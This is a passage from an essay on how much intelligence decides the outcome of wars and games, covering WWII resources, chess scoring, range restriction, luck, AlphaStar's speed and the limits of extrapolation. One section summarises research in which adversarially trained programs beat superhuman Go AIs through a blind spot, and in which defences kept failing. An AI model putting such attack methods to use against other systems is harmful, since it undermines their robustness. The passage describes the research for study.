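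The historian Richard Overy gives more weight to how well the Allies used their resources. In *Why the Allies Won*, he argues that their victory was not inevitable and that they had to learn to fight better before their factories could decide the war. Harrison himself quotes Overy's remark that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome". OnWar also objects to treating Harrison's ratios as proof that the Axis could never have won.

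Harrison agrees with Overy that the Axis failed to win quickly mainly for military reasons, and that the Allies had to resist long enough to bring their resources into use. They differ mainly over how likely the Allies were to lose despite their advantage in resources. In the ratio form of the contest success function, a 2 to 1 advantage gives a 67 per cent chance of victory when decisiveness is 1 and 80 per cent when it is 2. A 3.3 to 1 advantage raises these chances to 77 and 92 per cent. The war happened only once, so we can't tell from its result which of these figures is closest.

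Overy's argument is strongest on the eastern front, where resources were much more equal. The Soviet and German economies were about the same size before the war, and by 1942 the invasion had given Germany a substantial lead. How much each country could put into the fighting depended on the share of its economy that it devoted to war. In Harrison's example, Germany would have won if it had mobilised 60 per cent and the Soviet Union only 30. The Soviet government moved 44 per cent of national output from civilian to military use in two years, and eventually devoted about three fifths to the war. It relied on coercion, rationing, patriotism and a system that forced farmers to supply the towns, and Allied aid also helped.

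A large economy did not guarantee that a government could do this. In 1938, China had about three times the population of Japan and its colonies and roughly 1.4 times their output. But China was much poorer per person and had a civil war, and its economy collapsed after Japan invaded in 1937.

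## Why the effect of intelligence is hard to isolate

Researchers cannot rerun the Second World War with more or less intelligent leaders, so they have to compare different people, firms or armies. These comparisons can make intelligence look more or less important than it is.

### Judging skill by results

If a historian calls a general brilliant only because he won nine battles out of ten, it is circular to then explain those victories by his brilliance. The historians who scored leadership for the HERO database may have reasoned partly this way. An Elo rating has the same limitation. Because it is calculated from past results, it can predict a player's next result but can't explain why the player wins.

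One way out is to score decisions instead of results. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, did this for about 1.57 billion chess moves, mostly by ordinary online players but including over a million by leading grandmasters. For each move, a chess engine estimates the player's expected score after the best move and after the move the player chose. If the best move gives 0.60 and the chosen move gives 0.45, the player has lost 0.15 points. Adding up these losses gives the "game point loss", and

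raw intelligence score = result of the game − game point loss

Ismail then rescales the scores so that ordinary players average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test. These are some of the averages for world championship games.

| Player | Game point loss | Intelligence score |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan Anand | 0.40 | 159 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 0.41 | 161 |
| Garry Kasparov | 0.52 | 158 |
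| Wilhelm Steinitz | 1.30 | 143 |

The intelligence score includes the game's result, so only the game point loss avoids the circularity. On the rescaled measure, a win is worth about 19 points more than a loss with equally accurate moves. Carlsen's moves were slightly less accurate than Anand's, but he ranks higher because he scored about 0.59 points per game, compared with Anand's 0.48. Ismail suggests that Carlsen's style provokes more mistakes from his opponents. That may be true, but a player who was merely lucky would show the same pattern.

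Game point loss is also an imperfect measure. The move an engine rates highest isn't always the best one against a person, and strong players sometimes choose a slightly lower-rated move to improve their winning chances. Leela's traps in odds games would score badly for the same reason. Today's grandmasters also memorise engine moves before a game, which Steinitz could not do in 1886, so some of their accuracy comes from information. A study by Künn and colleagues, which Ismail cites, left out the first 15 moves of each game to reduce this problem.

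The judge also has to be much better than the players. When Ismail had chess engines judge each other, Stockfish's average loss was −0.14. A perfect judge could never give a loss below zero, so the other engines must have underrated some of Stockfish's moves. Wars and elections have no judge as good as a chess engine. Researchers could still ask experts to grade a general's decisions without telling them who won, though this is difficult with famous battles because the experts already know the outcome.

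### Comparing only the best

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation that occurs when researchers study only a narrow, selected part of the population. If R is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the selected group's standard deviation in ability divided by the population's, the correlation within the group is

r = R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in command, and an army promotes only people from a narrow band of ability, whose standard deviation is 40 per cent of the population's. The correlation among its officers is then 0.2/√0.79, or about 0.225. The share of the variance in success that ability explains falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, although a given difference in ability has the same effect as before.

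R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the formula in the other direction, to recover R from r:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, provides real data for checking the formula. Among several hundred people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, the scores had a correlation of 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation was only 0.43. The spread of their SAT scores was 51 per cent of the full group's. With that figure, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.68, close to the full group's 0.66.

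The correction worked because the selection used only one of the two scores. It also assumes that the relationship follows a straight line, with the same scatter at every level. Competitors in real contests have usually been selected by winning, which depends on practice and luck as well as ability. If a chess team admits anyone whose ability and practice add up to at least ten points, a player with nine points of ability needs only one of practice, while a player with two needs eight. Abler members will then tend to have practised less, even if ability and practice are unrelated among people in general. This could explain why the more intelligent children in the elite group that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied had practised less and were often weaker players. The correction can't fix such a result, because it never turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

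A better solution is to study the whole range of skill. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the International Chess Federation's database, which for decades recorded only strong players, with a German database that includes beginners. Studies using the international database regularly found that men and women differ in how they acquire skill. Studies using complete national databases also found differences in ratings, but could explain them by how many men and women took up chess and gave it up. The international database can't show this, because people who gave up early never appear in it.

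Selection can also distort comparisons between intelligence and other qualities. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* points out that university students may vary less in intelligence than the general population does, but not less in personality. Personality will then seem a better predictor of the students' careers than intelligence, even if intelligence is the better predictor in the general population.

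### Luck mistaken for genius

Suppose 200 equally good generals each fight ten battles, with an even chance of winning each one. The probability that a general wins at least eight is 56/1024, or 5.5 per cent, so about 11 of the 200 will do so by luck alone. A historian who wrote only about those 11 could easily attribute their success to bold decisions, even though some of the generals who won fewer battles probably made equally bold ones.

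Winning many battles is still some evidence of skill. Suppose 20 of the 200 generals are better and win 70 per cent of their battles on average, while the other 180 win half. About eight of the better generals and ten of the others will win at least eight of their ten battles. A general with such a record has a 44 per cent chance of being one of the better ones, compared with 10 per cent for a general picked at random, but he is still more likely to have been an ordinary general who got lucky.

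Later results can separate skill from luck. In their next ten battles, the successful generals would win an average of 5.9, compared with five if their records were entirely due to luck and at least eight if they were all as good as their records. Potter van Loon and colleagues used this method on poker players, ranking them on six months of results and testing them on the next six. It is harder to apply to generals, who rarely fight enough battles and may take better troops with them from one battle to the next.

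### Resources that intelligence creates

A side may have more resources because its ability led to better decisions earlier, and those resources then improve its chance of winning. In StarCraft II, a video game of war between two players, this whole process takes about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather materials for more buildings and soldiers. If one player has twice as many soldiers by the time they fight, it is largely because that player has played better.

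Resources can also come from inheritance. Suppose rulers who reason better by a certain amount are 20 percentage points more likely to win their wars, for these reasons.

| Source of the advantage | Added chance of winning |
|---|---|
| They use their armies better | 4 points |
| Their earlier decisions gave them larger armies | 10 points |
| They happened to inherit richer countries | 6 points |

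The true effect of the rulers' reasoning is 14 points. Comparing only rulers with equal armies gives an estimate of 4 points, because it removes the advantage they gained by using their reasoning to build larger armies. Ignoring resources altogether gives an estimate of 20 points, because it counts the advantage of inherited resources as an effect of reasoning.

To get 14, the researcher should hold equal only what each ruler had before making any decisions. In a game the starting point is obvious, but in history it depends on the question. Rome already had huge reserves of men when Hannibal invaded, so the commanders who faced him inherited those reserves. But Rome had them partly because earlier generations had made alliances across Italy. Someone comparing how well Rome and Carthage reasoned over several centuries should count some of that manpower as a result of good decisions.

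### When a weak player beats a strong one

Elo ratings assume that ability fits on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. This prediction fails in rock-paper-scissors if A always chooses paper, B rock and C scissors, because C beats A. Such a cycle is called non-transitive.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argued that non-transitive cycles are common at moderate levels of skill and fade as players get stronger. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found this pattern in online chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) reported the same for Chinese chess. On this evidence, a single rating should describe the best players well.

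Go provides an exception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. A 97 per cent score would put the program about 600 Elo points above KataGo, but it loses to most amateurs.

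The program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. Human experts have learned the trick and can beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none held against newly trained attackers.

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move.
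- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, after less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender's training had needed.
- They built a program with a different type of neural network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

The attackers owed much of their success to information. They could practise for as long as they needed against an opponent that didn't change, whereas a person who lost a ring of stones would be more careful the next time. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach even novices to defend against the trick. The results show that a player can be very strong on average and still have a blind spot that most amateurs don't have, but they don't suggest that a weak player can usually find a way to beat a strong one.

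Ordinary matches may never reveal such a blind spot, because the opponents aren't looking for it. To find one, researchers have to test a player against many kinds of opponent, including some trained specifically to beat it, and report the results separately instead of combining them into one rating.

### Speed mistaken for judgment

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its games of StarCraft II against the professionals TLO and MaNa. Critics said it had won by giving orders faster than any person could. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises one analysis, which found five-second bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute.

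Korzekwa (2019) examined recordings of AlphaStar's games in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. AlphaStar seemed slower than MaNa in their second game.

| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the game | 180 | 270 |
| Fastest five seconds | 495 | 615 |

MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where nearly every action served a purpose. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he couldn't confirm any rate above 450. AlphaStar reached close to 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the games, but that this was hard to prove. He had to judge for himself which actions were part of the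 fighting, and he wasn't an expert at the game.

Changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. In a later game, in January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that could see only part of the map at a time, as people do. That version had also trained less, and MaNa found a flaw in how it managed its units. Any of the three could explain its defeat.

Vinyals and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the limit on how fast the program could act, which was normally 22 actions in any five seconds. They trained a separate version under each limit, using a simplified setup with one map, and rated all the versions on the same scale.

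| Speed limit | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 1145 |
| 25% | 1419 |
| 50% | 1536 |
| Normal | 1540 |
| 200% | 1411 |
| No limit | 1392 |

Halving the speed made almost no difference, but cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395 points, which means an expected score of 9 per cent against the normal version. The faster versions were also weaker. The researchers suggest that these versions spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, the test measures how speed affects learning as well as play. It also doesn't measure how much speed helped against MaNa, because the versions played other programs.

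AlphaStar later played anonymously online with the normal limit on its clicking speed and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It therefore didn't need superhuman speed to beat most people, though it could still place its actions more precisely than a person with a mouse.

Whether speed should count as part of intelligence depends on the kind of speed. Finger speed is closer to a physical resource, but speed of thought is harder to classify, because a general who reaches the same decision in a tenth of the time has an advantage without having better judgment.

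### Gaps larger than those between people

Studies of cognitive ability compare people with each other, and their results may not apply to much larger differences in ability. Among ranked chess players, those one standard deviation higher in reasoning ability are rated about 21 points higher on average. If that trend continued, a player ten standard deviations above another would be rated only 210 points higher, with an expected score of 77 per cent. Stockfish is rated about 700 points above Carlsen, which gives it an expected score of 98 per cent against him. Stockfish has no score on a reasoning test, so this doesn't disprove the trend. But it shows that playing skill can go far beyond the human range, by means that comparisons between people would never reveal.

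There are several reasons to expect a very large gap in intelligence to matter more than the differences between people suggest. Some advantages appear only above a threshold. In Hit 15, for instance, a student who moves first and works out every step always wins, but one who works out only most of the steps may still lose. A more intelligent side may also discover options that no person has thought of, or use early gains to acquire more resources.

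There are also reasons to expect intelligence to matter less. Nobody can beat correct play in noughts and crosses, however able they are. In a chaotic system, a forecaster needs vastly better information to predict slightly further ahead. An army can't carry out a brilliant plan if it has no fuel. The defeats of the Go program KataGo show that a player who is much stronger on average can still have weaknesses.

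Even among humans, a trend in one group does not always hold in another. In the comparison by Vaci and colleagues, players entered the international database at a rating of about 1900 and then improved slowly, while the German players started as novices and improved much faster. Someone who extrapolated backwards from the international figures alone would badly underestimate how fast beginners learn.

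Researchers can reduce the guesswork by widening the gap in ability between opponents in steps and checking whether each step adds as much as the one before. In odds games with the chess engine Leela, each doubling of its search brought a slightly smaller gain. But this result applies to chess at those handicaps, and the pattern could differ in a contest with more undiscovered strategies.

### Designs that come closest to a causal answer

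Nobody can assign intelligence at random, but some study designs rule out most of the other explanations for a victory. In odds games, the organiser sets the players' resources, so those resources don't depend on inherited wealth or earlier good decisions. However, these games test playing skill rather than reasoning ability.

Random matching removes the distortion that comes from pairing players of similar strength, because the strength of the opposition no longer depends on the player. AlphaStar's anonymous games only partly achieved this. The website chose the opponents and maps, and opponents couldn't prepare for a machine, but the website matched players by rating. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly test whether an opponent could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

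A simulation lets researchers replay the same situation with different players. They could save a war game partway through, give the weaker side to a hundred different officers, and compare how often the more able ones win. Every officer would have the same troops and information, and luck would largely even out. But if the game were saved late, the officers could not show how well they build up their forces. The results would also be only as realistic as the simulation, which might leave out the friction Clausewitz described.

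In real wars, the closest equivalent is a sudden change of commander. If a general dies of an illness unrelated to the campaign, his army has a new commander but the same soldiers and weapons. Researchers could check whether the results of many such armies changed more than those of similar armies that kept their commanders. Dismissals are less useful because governments tend to dismiss generals after defeats. A general who has lost eight of ten evenly matched battles through bad luck can expect to win five of the next ten. An equally good replacement could expect the same, and would wrongly seem to have improved the army.

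A leader's death can also be misleading evidence of how much leadership matters. The smallpox that killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac had nothing to do with how well he led, but it was also killing his soldiers, so the Aztecs' later defeat can't show how much difference he made.
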